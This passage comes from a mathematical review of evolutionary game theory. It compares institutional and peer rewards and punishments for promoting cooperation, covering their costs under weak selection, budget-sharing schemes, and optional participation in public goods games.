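Nguyen and colleagues divide only the first term by a, not δ. Under weak selection the error is minor, because the first term is much larger than δ. With a = 0.5, β = 0.001 and a target of 0.7, their formula gives 35.6 instead of 36.7, and cooperation reaches 0.695. At β = 1 it gives 1.08 instead of 2.12. Only half of the 1.08 reaches the players, so cooperators still earn less than defectors and the long-run level of cooperation is practically zero.

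### Incentives that depend on the number of cooperators

An institution may pay more in some states than in others. Let θ(k) be the amount that it adds to the gap when there are k cooperators. The ratio of the fixation probabilities is a product over all mixed states, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Under rare mutation, therefore,

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} (δ + θ(k)))) ≈ 1/2 + (β/4) × Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} (δ + θ(k)).

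The long-run level depends only on the sum of the incentives over the states, not on how the institution distributes them.

Duong and colleagues (2024) study a scheme that rewards cooperators only while there are at most t of them. They argue that cooperators may manage without help once they are common, and that a budget spread over too many people may have little effect on any of them. The incentives sum to tθ, so the institution can pay in half as many states if it doubles the payment. In the donation game at β = 0.001, a target of 0.7 requires a total of 898. The institution could pay 18.3 in each of the 49 states, 89.8 in each of the first ten, or 898 only when there is a single cooperator.

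The sum also covers games in which δ varies. Duong and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that the average gap over the mixed states then replaces δ in the formula for the required θ. In the earlier snowdrift game with 50 drivers, this average is −58/49, so a constant reward of about 1.18 for shovelling brings the long-run level to one half. Selection still acts in this case, since shovellers have the higher payoff when there are fewer than 25 of them and the lower payoff when there are more than 25, but the two effects cancel.

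Their other example is the collective risk game, a model of climate action. Each member of a group can contribute part of an endowment, and if too few contribute, everyone risks losing what they have. Suppose the endowment is 1, a contribution costs 0.1, the risk of loss is 40 per cent, and 50 players meet in groups of five. The gaps sum to −1.3 however many contributors the group needs, so a constant incentive of about 0.027 is enough for a cooperation level of one half under rare mutation.

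A scheme that adds θ(k) when there are k cooperators produces the same long-run level of cooperation as one that adds θ(N − k), because reversing the order of the incentives leaves their sum unchanged. Under rare mutation, the two levels are exactly equal for any β. At other mutation rates, they are equal to first order in β, because a population under neutral drift is as likely to have k cooperators as N − k.

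### Sharing a fixed budget

So far, the institution has spent a fixed amount on each target, so its total spending has varied with the number of targets. Suppose instead that it spends the same total M in every mixed state and divides it equally among its targets. With k cooperators, each cooperator receives a reward of M/k, or each defector receives a punishment of M/(N − k). Swapping k and N − k turns one amount into the other, and by this symmetry the two schemes produce the same long-run level of cooperation to first order when they are equally efficient.

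In both cases the incentives sum to M × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), which is 4.48M for N = 50. A cooperation level of one half in the donation game requires a total of 51, so M must be about 11.4. A more efficient scheme has a proportionally larger sum and produces more cooperation.

The schemes still differ in how often the population switches between full cooperation and full defection. Rewards are largest when cooperators are rare, so they do most to help a lone cooperator take over, whereas punishments are largest when defectors are rare, so they do more to stop a lone defector from taking over. With M = 11.4 and β = 0.001, Nρ is about 1.014 for both kinds of mutant under reward and about 0.986 for both under punishment. The population spends half its time in cooperation under either scheme, but each period of cooperation or defection lasts about three per cent longer under punishment.

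*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar budget in an infinite population, but divides it within each group of n players. If the budget is s per player and a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's average reward is s(1 − (1 − x)ⁿ)/x and a defector's average punishment is s(1 − xⁿ)/(1 − x). *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* gives the reward as s times the sum 1 + (1 − x) + … + (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ and the punishment as the same expression with x in place of 1 − x. In groups of five with 10 per cent cooperators, the average reward is 4.1s and the average punishment is 1.1s. With 90 per cent cooperators, the average reward is 1.1s and the average punishment is 4.1s.

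Reward and punishment are equal at an even split, so Chen and colleagues propose rewarding cooperators below 50 per cent cooperation and punishing defectors above it. In the finite population, making this switch with the whole budget M raises the sum of the incentives from 4.48M to 7.59M, and a budget of only 6.7 is enough for a level of one half. With fixed payments per head, combining the schemes does not affect the level. Duong and colleagues' 2022 paper analyses a scheme that uses whichever of reward or punishment is cheaper in the current state. Either one adds the same θ to the gap, so the choice changes only the spending.

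### Why punishment does better in an infinite population

Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025) reached a different conclusion about fixed budgets in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*. They used the replicator-mutator equation, which describes an infinite population without random fluctuations. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, while copying errors and spontaneous switching bring back the losing strategy. The institution shares its budget within groups as in the model of Chen and colleagues. If the budget is large enough, the equation has a stable mixture in which more than half the population cooperates. The share of cooperators in this mixture is highest under pure punishment, lower when punishment and reward are combined, and lowest under pure reward. This extends a comparison in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward* (Dong,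 Sasaki and Zhang, 2019), which covered populations without copying errors.

The proof of this ranking assumes that reward and punishment are equally efficient, so the disagreement comes from the states that the population visits. An infinite population settles at one mixture, so only the incentive at that mixture affects the long-run level. When more than half the population cooperates, each defector's share of the budget is larger than a cooperator's would be, because there are fewer defectors to divide it among. A small population under weak selection visits the states below one half almost as often as those above, and the advantage of rewards in the lower half offsets the advantage of punishments in the upper half.

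By the same reasoning, rewards should do better in an infinite population if the budget is too small to bring cooperation to one half. Solving the equation for particular values confirms this. The table uses groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1, no copying errors, and spontaneous switching at a rate of 0.05 in each direction.

| Budget per player | Cooperators under reward | Cooperators under punishment |
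|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 15% |
| 0.21 | 51% | 28% or 90%, depending on the start |
| 1 | 93% | 99% |

When half the players cooperate, a budget of about 0.206 per player offsets the defectors' advantage under either scheme. With a slightly larger budget, rewards bring the population to a nearly even mixture from any starting point. Punishment produces far more cooperation than rewards do if at least about half the players cooperate at the start, but far less otherwise. Balabanova and colleagues likewise note that cooperation may fail if it starts too low. Their conclusion that punishment is more efficient than reward therefore applies when the budget is large or cooperation is already common.

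A finite population behaves similarly if it is large, mutation is frequent and selection is strong enough to keep it near one mixture of cooperators and defectors. Reward and punishment are then no longer equally effective for the same budget. If mutation is rare enough that the population is almost always uniform, they remain equally effective at any selection strength. For 50 players in the same public goods game, both schemes then reach one-half cooperation at a budget of 0.19 per player.

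## What does each scheme cost under weak selection?

A reward and a punishment of the same size have the same effect on cooperation, so an institution that cares only about cooperation should choose the cheaper one. Its spending depends on how many players it rewards or punishes and for how long, and both vary by chance. Han and Tran-Thanh (2018) therefore calculate an expected total in *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*. They multiply the institution's spending per step in each mixed state by the average number of steps the population spends there, and add the results. They count steps from when a mutant appears in a uniform population until the population is uniform again. The mutant is equally likely to be a cooperator among defectors or a defector among cooperators. Most later papers on institutional incentives use this expected cost, and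 Duong and Han derive exact formulas for it.

### How long does the population spend in each state?

Suppose that the population drifts neutrally under the Fermi rule and now has j cooperators. In one step, their number changes with probability j(N − j)/N², and a rise is as likely as a fall. After a rise, the chance of reaching full cooperation before returning to j is 1/(N − j). After a fall, the chance of reaching full defection before returning to j is 1/j. The chance that the population leaves state j for good in a given step is therefore

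(1/2) × [j(N − j)/N²] × [1/(N − j) + 1/j] = 1/(2N).

Once the population has reached j cooperators, it spends 2N steps there on average, whatever j is. The states differ only in how likely the population is to reach them. The descendants of a lone cooperator reach j copies with probability 1/j, so the average number of steps with j cooperators is 2N/j. If the mutant is a defector, the average is 2N/(N − j) by the same reasoning. The two add up to

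2N/j + 2N/(N − j) = 2N²/(j(N − j)).

Since the two kinds of mutant are equally likely, the expected number of steps is half this sum. A scheme that spends C(j) per step when there are j cooperators therefore has an expected cost of

E = N² × Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} C(j)/(j(N − j)).

In a population of 50, the process spends an average of 51 steps with one cooperator, 51 with 49 cooperators and four with 25. The total over all mixed states is 448 steps, twice the 224 found earlier for the Moran process. Under neutral drift, the number of cooperators changes twice as often in the Moran process, so Moran updating halves every cost in this formula and leaves the ranking of the schemes unchanged.

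The amounts are large partly because the institution pays at every step. Duong and Han call the spending in each state a cost per generation, but a step under the Fermi rule is a single comparison between two players. If the institution paid once per generation of N steps, it would spend 1/N as much under any scheme.

### Reward, punishment and the smaller group

An institution that rewards every cooperator spends C(j) = jθ. The factor j cancels, and the cost is N²θ times the sum of 1/(N − j). Punishing every defector costs C(j) = (N − j)θ per step, which leaves the sum of 1/j instead. The two sums contain the same terms in opposite order, so both schemes cost

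E = N²θH, with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1).

Duong and Han prove the same limit as selection strength approaches zero. For 50 players, H is 4.48 and either scheme costs about 11,200θ per mutant. Over 448 steps, that is 25θ per step, as expected if half the players are targets on average. The limit does not depend on the game because payoffs do not affect neutral drift. Duong and colleagues (2025) obtain it for all two-player, two-strategy games and for the collective risk game.

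A mixed scheme can do much better. If the institution knows how many players cooperate, it can reward the cooperators while they are the smaller group and punish the defectors once defectors are. The payoff gap rises by θ in every state, as under the pure schemes, so the long-run level of cooperation is the same. The cost, however, is only

E = N²θ × Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} 1/max(j, N − j).

For 50 players, the sum is 1.37 for the mixed scheme and 4.48 for either pure scheme, so the mixed scheme costs less than a third as much. Its advantage increases with population size because the pure schemes' sum, H, grows like the logarithm of N, while the mixed scheme's sum stays bounded, as Duong and colleagues showed in their paper on hybrid incentives. When reward and punishment are equally efficient, the mixed scheme's sum approaches 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. With 1,000 players, the pure schemes cost 5.4 times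 as much as the mixed one.

The same paper proves that the mixed scheme never costs more than a pure one, at any selection strength. All three schemes change the payoff gap by the same amount, so the population spends the same time in each state whichever scheme is used. In each state, the mixed scheme costs only as much as the cheaper of the two pure schemes.

When reward and punishment are not equally efficient, the institution should switch between them at a different point. If a punishment changes payoffs by twice as much per unit spent as a reward does, punishing a defector costs half as much as an equally effective reward, so the institution should switch to punishment once a third of the players cooperate. For a population of 50, with θ now standing for the change in the target's payoff, the cost factor in this example is 4.48 for reward, 2.24 for punishment and 0.94 for the mixed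 scheme. If one instrument is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, the institution should use it in every state. Duong and colleagues' formulas are correct on this point, but they swap the conditions for using only reward and only punishment in their explanation.

An institution has to recognise cooperators to reward them all. To make the saving from the mixed scheme, it also has to know at every moment which group is smaller.

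### Rewards that stop when cooperation spreads

Han and Tran-Thanh study a scheme that rewards each cooperator only while there are at most t of them. Under neutral drift it costs

E = N²θ × [1/(N − 1) + 1/(N − 2) + … + 1/(N − t)].

With 50 players and t = 25, the factor in brackets is 0.70, compared with 4.48 for rewards in every state, so the scheme costs 84 per cent less. It pays in 25 of the 49 mixed states, so by the sum rule for cooperation it has about half the effect. The remaining states are so expensive because rewards in those states go to many players at once.

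For t = 1, where the institution pays only a lone cooperator, the formula gives N²θ/(N − 1). In their 2024 paper on such schemes, Duong and colleagues give a much longer expression for this limit, with two alternating sums of binomial coefficients. These sums equal (N − 1)/2^(N−2) and (N − 2)/2^(N−3), and substituting them reduces the expression to N²θ/(N − 1).

Han and Tran-Thanh computed costs for 100 players in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. For β between 0.001 and 0.1, the cheapest way to reach a target was to stop rewarding cooperators once their number reached an intermediate threshold. The range of thresholds that cost less than permanent rewards was widest when selection was weakest. At β = 1, the best choice was to reward cooperators in every mixed state.

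Their comparison holds the reward per player fixed, which makes it slightly uneven. Permanent rewards of a given size produce more cooperation than rewards that stop at t, so part of the saving from stopping comes from exceeding the target by less. It would be fairer to adjust the size of the payments so that every scheme produces the same level of cooperation.

### Cost per unit of effect

Under weak selection, the long-run level depends on the sum of the incentives over the mixed states. Suppose that the institution increases this sum by one unit by raising the incentive in state j alone. If it does so through rewards, it pays j cooperators for an average of N²/(j(N − j)) steps, which costs

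N²/(N − j).

Achieving the same effect through punishments means paying for N − j defectors over the same number of steps, which costs N²/j. In a population of 50, a unit of effect costs 51 through rewards when there is one cooperator, 100 when there are 25 and 2,500 when there are 49. Through punishments, it costs 2,500, 100 and 51 respectively.

Rewards are cheapest when cooperators are rare. The population spends many steps in these states, which raises the cost of any incentive, but having few recipients lowers the cost of rewards by slightly more. When cooperators are common, the population also spends many steps in each state, but nearly everyone collects a reward, so rewards cost more.

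The next table applies these prices to the donation game with N = 50, b = 2 and c = 1. Every scheme brings the long-run level of cooperation to one half under rare mutation, which requires the incentives to sum to 51. The costs are the limits as selection strength goes to zero.

| Scheme | Payment per target | Expected cost per mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Punish defectors while at most 25 players cooperate | 2.04 | 19,461 |
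| Reward all cooperators, or punish all defectors | 1.04 | 11,655 |
| Spend a fixed budget on rewards, or on punishments | 11.4 divided by the number of targets | 5,100 |
| Reward cooperators while there are at most 25 | 2.04 | 3,587 |
| Reward or punish the smaller group | 1.04 | 3,556 |
| Spend a fixed budget on the smaller group | 6.7 divided by the number of targets | 3,009 |
| Reward cooperators while there are at most 10 | 5.1 | 2,877 |
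| Reward a lone cooperator only | 51 | 2,602 |

Han and Tran-Thanh's conclusion still holds under the fairer comparison. Rewards that stop at 25 cooperators cost less than a third as much as permanent rewards that produce the same level of cooperation. Stopping at 25 costs almost the same as the mixed scheme, which spreads smaller payments over twice as many states.

The first row covers threshold punishment, which Duong and colleagues (2024) define in the same way as threshold reward, so the institution punishes only while defection is widespread. Under weak selection, this costs more than punishing in every state. The institution would save money by punishing only when few defectors are left.

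No scheme costs less than the one in the last row, although punishing a lone defector by 51 costs the same. The last-row scheme is hardly practical, since it requires a payment of 51 times the cost of cooperating when exactly one person cooperates. Stopping at ten cooperators achieves most of the saving and costs only about 11 per cent more than the minimum.

Chen and colleagues derived a similar rule for switching incentives by finding the use of a fixed budget that leaves defectors with the smallest advantage. If punishment is more efficient than reward, the switch from reward to punishment should come before half the population cooperates. In their model, having fewer targets means more money for each one, whereas here the payment per target is fixed, so having fewer targets lowers the total cost. As an illustration, they cite the sociologist Pamela Oliver's example of an arts fund that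 needs gifts from only five per cent of the public. The fund can reward donors by printing their names in a programme, whereas punishing the other 95 per cent would be wasteful.

### The first-order difference between reward and punishment

Reward and punishment cost the same only in the limit of no selection. To find which is cheaper when β is small but positive, write x for β(θ + δ). This is positive when the incentive more than offsets the cooperators' disadvantage. Duong and Han show that, after a lone cooperator appears, the expected number of steps with j cooperators is

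[N²/(j(N − j))] × (1 + exp(x)) × [exp((N − 1)x) − exp((j − 1)x)] / [exp(Nx) − 1].

After a lone defector appears, exp(jx) − 1 replaces the expression in the second pair of square brackets. Multiplying these counts by the spending in each state and subtracting one scheme's cost from the other's gives

E(reward) − E(punishment) = [N²θ(1 + exp(x))/(2S)] × Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} exp((j − 1)x) × [1/(N − j) − 1/j],

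where S is the sum 1 + exp(x) + … + exp((N − 1)x). When x is zero, the terms for j and N − j cancel. When x is small, exp((j − 1)x) is close to 1 + (j − 1)x and the factor in front of the sum is close to Nθ. The remaining sum is x times NH − 2(N − 1), so to first order

E(reward) − E(punishment) ≈ N²θβ(θ + δ) × [H − 2(N − 1)/N].

The last bracket is zero for two players because the only mixed state then has one cooperator and one defector. It is positive for every larger population and equals 2.52 for 50 players.

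The general expression agrees to first order in x with Duong and Han's explicit formulas for three players. The difference between their two formulas is (9θ/4) × (exp(2x) − 1)/(1 + exp(x) + exp(2x)), which is close to 1.5θx when x is small. The general expression gives 9θx × (3/2 − 4/3), which is also 1.5θx. In the donation game with b = 2, c = 1, θ = 3 and β = 0.1, the exact difference is 0.449 and the first-order value is 0.45, while each scheme costs about 40.

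The sign of the difference is the sign of θ + δ. Rewards are cheaper if θ is below −δ, and punishments are cheaper if it is above. Duong and Han prove that this holds at any selection strength, using a rule about the signs of a polynomial's coefficients. Pairing the states gives a shorter proof. For j below N/2, the terms for j and N − j in the exact sum add up to

[1/j − 1/(N − j)] × [exp((N − j − 1)x) − exp((j − 1)x)].

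The first bracket is positive and the second has the same sign as x, so every pair's contribution to the difference has the same sign. Intuitively, an incentive above −δ gives cooperators the advantage, so the population spends more of its mixed periods in states with many cooperators, where there are many individuals to reward and few to punish.

An incentive of −δ also produces a cooperation level of one half. Punishment is therefore cheaper for an institution that wants a cooperating majority, and reward is cheaper for one that would accept a cooperating minority.

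Under weak selection, however, rewards and punishments cost almost the same. With 50 players, β = 0.001 and θ = 2 in the donation game, rewards cost about 12 more than punishments, out of a total of roughly 22,400. A 0.1% difference in efficiency between them would affect the cost more.

In the Moran process with exponential fitness, the same expansion gives a difference of the same absolute size as under the Fermi rule, but the costs are half as large. Relative to the cost, the difference is therefore twice as large, though still far below one per cent in this example. It is relatively larger because the Moran process changes state less often when the fitter type is common, as the copy then usually replaces a player of the same type, so the process spends more time in the states that selection favours.

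### Which uniform state does the mutant appear in?

The near tie between reward and punishment depends on averaging over the two kinds of mutant. For each kind separately, the costs are far apart. These are the neutral values for 50 players:

| Scheme | After a lone cooperator appears | After a lone defector appears | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward all cooperators | 4,900θ | 17,496θ | 11,198θ |
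| Punish all defectors | 17,496θ | 4,900θ | 11,198θ |
| Reward or punish the smaller group | 3,416θ | 3,416θ | 3,416θ |

If the population starts with only defectors, rewards cost less than a third as much as punishments. If it starts with only cooperators, the reverse is true. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separately calculated the costs of establishing cooperation from a single cooperator and restoring it after a single defector appeared. Punishment was cheaper than reward for restoring cooperation, and their switching policy was the cheapest for both tasks.

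Equal weights are a natural choice if the institution knows nothing about the starting point. Duong and colleagues defend equal weights in their paper on hybrid incentives and again in 2024, pointing out that many simulations start from a uniform population and stop when the population is uniform again. The expected cost then covers a single episode, which ends when one strategy has taken over and before another mutant appears. In the 2024 paper, they also analyse a start with only defectors, which an institution may well find if there have been no incentives before.

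Equal weights are less suitable for an institution that operates indefinitely. If the population cooperates for a share p of the time and mutation is rare and symmetric, a share p of the mutants are defectors who appear among cooperators. Only the remaining 1 − p are cooperators who appear among defectors. Duong and colleagues' 2025 paper adopts these weights. The limit for vanishing selection is still N²θH, because p approaches one half. The first-order difference between reward and punishment, however, becomes N times as large:

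E(reward) − E(punishment) ≈ N³θβ(θ + δ) × [H − 2(N − 1)/N].

Selection changes p by an amount that builds up over all N − 1 mixed states, and p determines how often the institution faces the kind of mutant that makes each scheme expensive. This effect is N − 1 times as large as the one in the earlier formula, which came only from the path the population takes after a given mutant appears. With θ = 2 and β = 0.001, rewards cost about 600 more than punishments, or nearly three per cent, whereas the earlier formula gave a difference of 12.

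*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 paper still use the older measure, which weights the two starting states equally. In comparisons between reward and punishment, the choice of weights can matter more than the selection strength.

### The cost of uniform populations

The expected cost also leaves out what the institution spends while the population is uniform, which is almost all the time when mutation is rare. With 50 players and a mutation rate of 0.00001, the population is mixed only about 0.2 per cent of the time under the Fermi rule. Once everyone cooperates, the next defector takes about 200,000 steps to appear. An institution that keeps rewarding everybody spends 10 million θ in that time, but the expected cost of rewards per mutant is only about 11,200θ.

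If uniform states count, the average cost per step is easy to find. An institution that rewards every cooperator spends θ times the number of cooperators, whose long-run average is Np. An institution that punishes every defector spends θ times the number of defectors. The costs per step are therefore

Nθp for reward and Nθ(1 − p) for punishment.

These expressions are exact at any selection strength and mutation rate. Their ratio is p/(1 − p), the odds of cooperation. Reward is cheaper when p is below one half, and punishment is cheaper when p is above it. With symmetric mutation, these conditions are again θ < −δ and θ > −δ, respectively. Duong and Han's theorem about which scheme is cheaper therefore also holds under the new measure, but the size of the difference changes greatly.

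The next table compares the three measures for a target of 70 per cent cooperation in the donation game, with 50 players and β = 0.001. This target requires an incentive of 18.3. At that incentive, selection is no longer very weak, so the first two rows use the exact number of steps in each state instead of the number under neutral drift. The last row assumes a mutation rate of 0.00001.

| Measure | Reward | Punishment | Smaller group |
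|---|---|---|---|
| Per mutant, both kinds equally likely | 206,000 | 204,000 | 63,000 |
| Per mutant, long-run weights | 245,000 | 151,000 | 59,000 |
| Per step, uniform states included | 642 | 275 | 0.3 |

Under the usual measure, the costs of reward and punishment differ by one per cent. With long-run weights, rewards cost 1.6 times as much as punishments, and with uniform states included they cost 2.3 times as much. The ratio rises quickly with the target level of cooperation. At 90 per cent, rewards cost nine times as much per step. Punishment is cheaper because it costs nothing when everyone cooperates, whereas the institution must pay a reward to every cooperator.

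The mixed scheme gains the most from the change of measure. The smaller group is empty in both uniform states, so the institution pays only in the brief mixed periods, and its cost per step is proportional to the mutation rate. Rewards that stop once cooperators reach a certain number have the same advantage. By the usual measure, the mixed scheme costs about a third as much as the pure ones, but under rare mutation its cost per step can be hundreds or thousands of times lower than theirs.

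The usual measure is still the right one for an institution that suspends all payments whenever the population is uniform. In the model, this does not affect cooperation as long as payments resume as soon as a mutant appears, because selection cannot change a uniform population. Real people might stop cooperating if they knew that their rewards would end once everyone cooperated, but the model's players only copy others and cannot anticipate this.

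## Do rewards and punishments between players work in the same way?

Institutional rewards and punishments of the same size change the payoff gap equally in every state. Rewards and punishments between players do not, because rewarding or punishing lowers a player's own payoff, and how often a player does either depends on whom they meet.

Suppose that after each donation game a player can give up ε of its own payoff to change its partner's payoff by s. A punisher cooperates and then subtracts s from the payoff of any partner who defected. A rewarder cooperates and then adds s to the payoff of any partner who cooperated. Defectors neither punish nor reward. The entries below are the payoffs of the player named on the left.

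| | Against a punisher | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | b − c | −c − ε |
| Defector | b − s | 0 |

| | Against a rewarder | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarder | b − c + s − ε | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

### Punishers or rewarders against defectors

In a large population, the more common strategy in the long run is the one with the larger sum of payoffs in its row. For punishers this means b − 2c − ε > b − s, and for rewarders b − 2c + s − ε > b. Both conditions reduce to

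s − ε > 2c.

An institution needs to add only about c to the payoff gap to reach the same point. Players need a net incentive twice that size because an incentive occurs only if one of the two partners is a punisher or rewarder, and on average across the mixed states, only half the players are.

The two schemes differ in how easily they get started. The one-third law counts payoffs against defectors twice, so selection favours a lone punisher if

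s − 2ε > 3c,

and a lone rewarder if

s − ε > 3c.

A lone punisher meets only defectors and pays ε every time, while each defector meets the punisher in only one of its N − 1 games. A lone rewarder has nobody to reward, so it pays nothing beyond the cost of cooperating. When defectors are rare, punishers almost never pay and a lone defector loses s in every game, whereas rewarders pay at almost every meeting. With i punishers or rewarders in the population, the payoff gap is

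δ + [is − (N − i)ε]/(N − 1) for punishers and δ + (i − 1)(s − ε)/(N − 1) for rewarders,

where δ is the gap without incentives. Summed over all mixed states, the incentives come to N(s − ε)/2 for punishers and (N − 2)(s − ε)/2 for rewarders. Under rare mutation the long-run level depends only on this sum, so the two schemes nearly tie even though they help in different states.

The small remaining difference arises because rewarders cannot reward themselves. It matters most in a population of two, whose only mixed state has one rewarder and one defector, so nobody receives a reward. The conditions of Antal, Nowak and Traulsen give the thresholds for any N. In the table, K is (N − 1)c + b, and the values in brackets are the smallest sufficient s for N = 50, b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 1.

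| | Punishers | Rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| More common than defectors | N(s − ε) > 2K (3.04) | (N − 2)(s − ε) > 2K (3.125) |
| Selection favours a lone one | (N + 1)s − (2N − 1)ε > 3K (4.94) | (N − 2)(s − ε) > 3K (4.19) |

An incentive of s = 4.5 lies between the two thresholds for a lone invader. With β = 0.001 it gives these results:

| | Punishers | Rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| Nρ of a lone punisher or rewarder | 0.996 | 1.002 |
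| Nρ of a lone defector | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Long-run share of cooperation, rare mutation | 0.509 | 0.508 |

Punishers are slightly worse than rewarders at entering a population of defectors and slightly better at keeping defectors out, and the two effects almost cancel.

### Cooperators who do not punish

Some players may cooperate but leave the punishing to others. They save ε whenever they meet a defector and still benefit if punishment makes defectors rarer. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) calls this a second-order social dilemma, because punishment is itself a contribution that benefits everyone.

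With a third strategy in the population, the comparison requires the abundance rule of Antal, Traulsen and colleagues. Let a_ki be the payoff of strategy k against strategy i, and let there be n strategies. Under weak selection and rare mutation in a large population, strategy k has a long-run share of about

(1/n) × (1 + βN L_k/2), where L_k = (1/n) × Σ_i (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii).

Each term in the sum compares strategy k with another strategy i, and is positive if a lone k player is more likely to take over a population of i players than a lone i player is to take over a population of k players. Strategy k exceeds its neutral share of 1/n if it does well enough on average across these comparisons, even if it loses some of them.

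The next table gives three times L for ordinary cooperators, defectors and one kind of player who punishes or rewards.

| | With punishers | With rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperators | −2c | 2ε − 2c |
| Defectors | 4c + ε − s | 4c + ε − s |
| Punishers or rewarders | s − ε − 2c | s − 3ε − 2c |

Two of the three strategies cooperate, so the neutral level of cooperation is now two thirds. Cooperation exceeds it only if L is negative for defectors, which requires

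s − ε > 4c.

The presence of ordinary cooperators thus doubles the incentive needed. Defectors have an advantage of 2c over ordinary cooperators, and punishers have to offset both this and the 2c they lose by cooperating themselves. Punishers make up more than a third of the population once s − ε is above 2c, and they outnumber defectors once it is above 3c. When s − ε is between 3c and 4c, punishers are the most common strategy, but total cooperation is still below its neutral level.

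Ordinary cooperators weaken punishment even though they have no direct advantage over punishers. When no defectors are present, the two earn the same, so either can replace the other by neutral drift. Rewarders do worse against ordinary cooperators, who receive rewards but give none. The contest between these two adds 2ε to the ordinary cooperators' total and subtracts 2ε from the rewarders'. Since both cooperate, this shift does not affect total cooperation to first order, and the value for defectors is the same in both columns.

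When a population contains ordinary cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders, two of the defectors' three rivals use incentives, and defectors fall below their neutral share of one quarter if s − ε is above 3c. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, study these four strategies in infinite populations and on square lattices. In their equations, a punisher earns less than an ordinary cooperator by an amount proportional to the share of defectors, and a rewarder earns less by an amount proportional to the share of non-defectors. They find that peer punishment raises cooperation most, and that an institution raises cooperation much more by subsidising punishers and rewarders than by subsidising ordinary cooperators, which has little effect. Under the abundance rule, a given payment per head lowers the defectors'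 share equally whichever cooperating strategy receives it, so this second result must come from stronger selection or from the lattice.

### When three types are present at once

Punishment and reward are nearly tied when mutation is rare, but punishment has the advantage when mutation is more frequent. If mutation is frequent enough to keep all three strategies about equally common, each strategy's success depends on its average payoff against the whole mixture. A punisher then loses payoff by punishing defectors in a third of its meetings, while a rewarder loses payoff by rewarding in the other two thirds. Defectors fall below one third of the population if 2s − ε > 6c with punishers and if 2s − 2ε > 6c with rewarders. For c = ε = 1, these thresholds are s = 3.5 and s = 4, compared with 5 for both schemes under rare mutation.

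Fixation is also harder to calculate with three types, because the population no longer moves along a single line. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia, 2026) solves the problem to first order for large populations. In this solution, a type's chance of taking over is its initial share, which is its chance under neutral drift, plus a correction that is a polynomial in the shares of the different types. The polynomial's coefficients come from a set of linear equations, and the number of equations does not depend on N. In the paper's simplest case, where each type has a constant fitness, a type's chance exceeds its initial share exactly when its fitness is above the average of the initial population.

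The same method works for the payoffs here. If a share y of the population starts as defectors, a share z as punishers and the rest as ordinary cooperators, the defectors' chance of taking over is about

y + (βNy/6) × [3c(1 − y) − 3sz + (s + ε)z(1 + y)].

If the three types start in equal numbers, this is below one third when 5s − 4ε > 18c. With rewarders in place of punishers, the condition is 5s − 5ε > 18c. For c = ε = 1, s must therefore be above 4.4 with punishers and above 4.6 with rewarders. Punishment has the advantage here because ordinary cooperators are present from the start, and rewarders spend money on them as well as on each other.

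### Optional participation

Hauert and colleagues asked how punishers could establish themselves in a population of defectors. Players either join a public goods game in groups of up to five, with r = 3 and c = 1, or stay out and receive a fixed income of 1. After the game, each punisher fines every defector in the group 1, at a cost of 0.3 per fine. The population of N = 100 evolves by the Moran process with selection strength β = 0.249. For cooperators and defectors in the compulsory game, β × N × |δ| is about 11, so selection is far from weak.

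Under rare mutation, the long-run shares are:

| | Punishers | Ordinary cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory game | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Optional game | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Optional game without punishers | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Optional game, non-participants also fined | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

The option to stay out lets a population recover from defection. If everyone defects, the game yields nothing and non-participants do better. Once most players stay out, the groups that form are small and cooperators can earn more than defectors. Punishers can also enter at this stage, because there are few defectors to punish. Fining non-participants partly blocks this recovery and reduces cooperation. Fining cooperators who fail to punish has little effect, because these fines occur only when punishers, ordinary cooperators and defectors are all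 present, which is rare when mutation is rare.

The compulsory game has a different outcome under weak selection. A player in a group of five has four partners, so the incentives in the contest between punishers and defectors sum to 4 × 100 × (1 − 0.3)/2, or 140, while the cost of cooperating sums to 42. Punishers therefore win this contest by 98, and defectors win theirs against ordinary cooperators by 42. At a selection strength of 0.001, the long-run shares are 34.4 per cent punishers, 32.9 per cent ordinary cooperators and 32.7 per cent defectors. Selection even favours a lone punisher among defectors, with an Nρ of about 1.007. Defectors win completely in the table because selection there is strong. A lone punisher earns about 1.6 less than the defectors around it, and at a selection strength of 0.249 it almost never survives long enough for its fines to matter.

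The option to stay out can help cooperators under weak selection too, even without punishment. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues give an example in which two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 11 and the cooperator earns 1. With only these two strategies, defectors are more common. Now suppose some players stay out, and any interaction with them gives both sides 0. Cooperators then become the most common when mutation is rare, because they earn much more among themselves than defectors do and so beat the non-participants by a wider margin. If Nu is above 2, defectors are again the most common.

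### Individual against pooled punishment

Players can also fund punishment in advance. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares peer punishers with pool punishers, who pay into a common fund before the game starts. The paper likens this to paying towards a police force. Pool punishers pay even if nobody defects, so they lose to ordinary cooperators, just as rewarders do. However, paying in advance shows who has not paid, so the fund can also fine ordinary cooperators.

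Their exact results are for rare mutation and infinitely strong selection, under which players always copy higher earners and never lower ones. With 100 players and an optional game, they are:

- Peer punishers alone make up 94 per cent of the population, whether or not they also fine ordinary cooperators.
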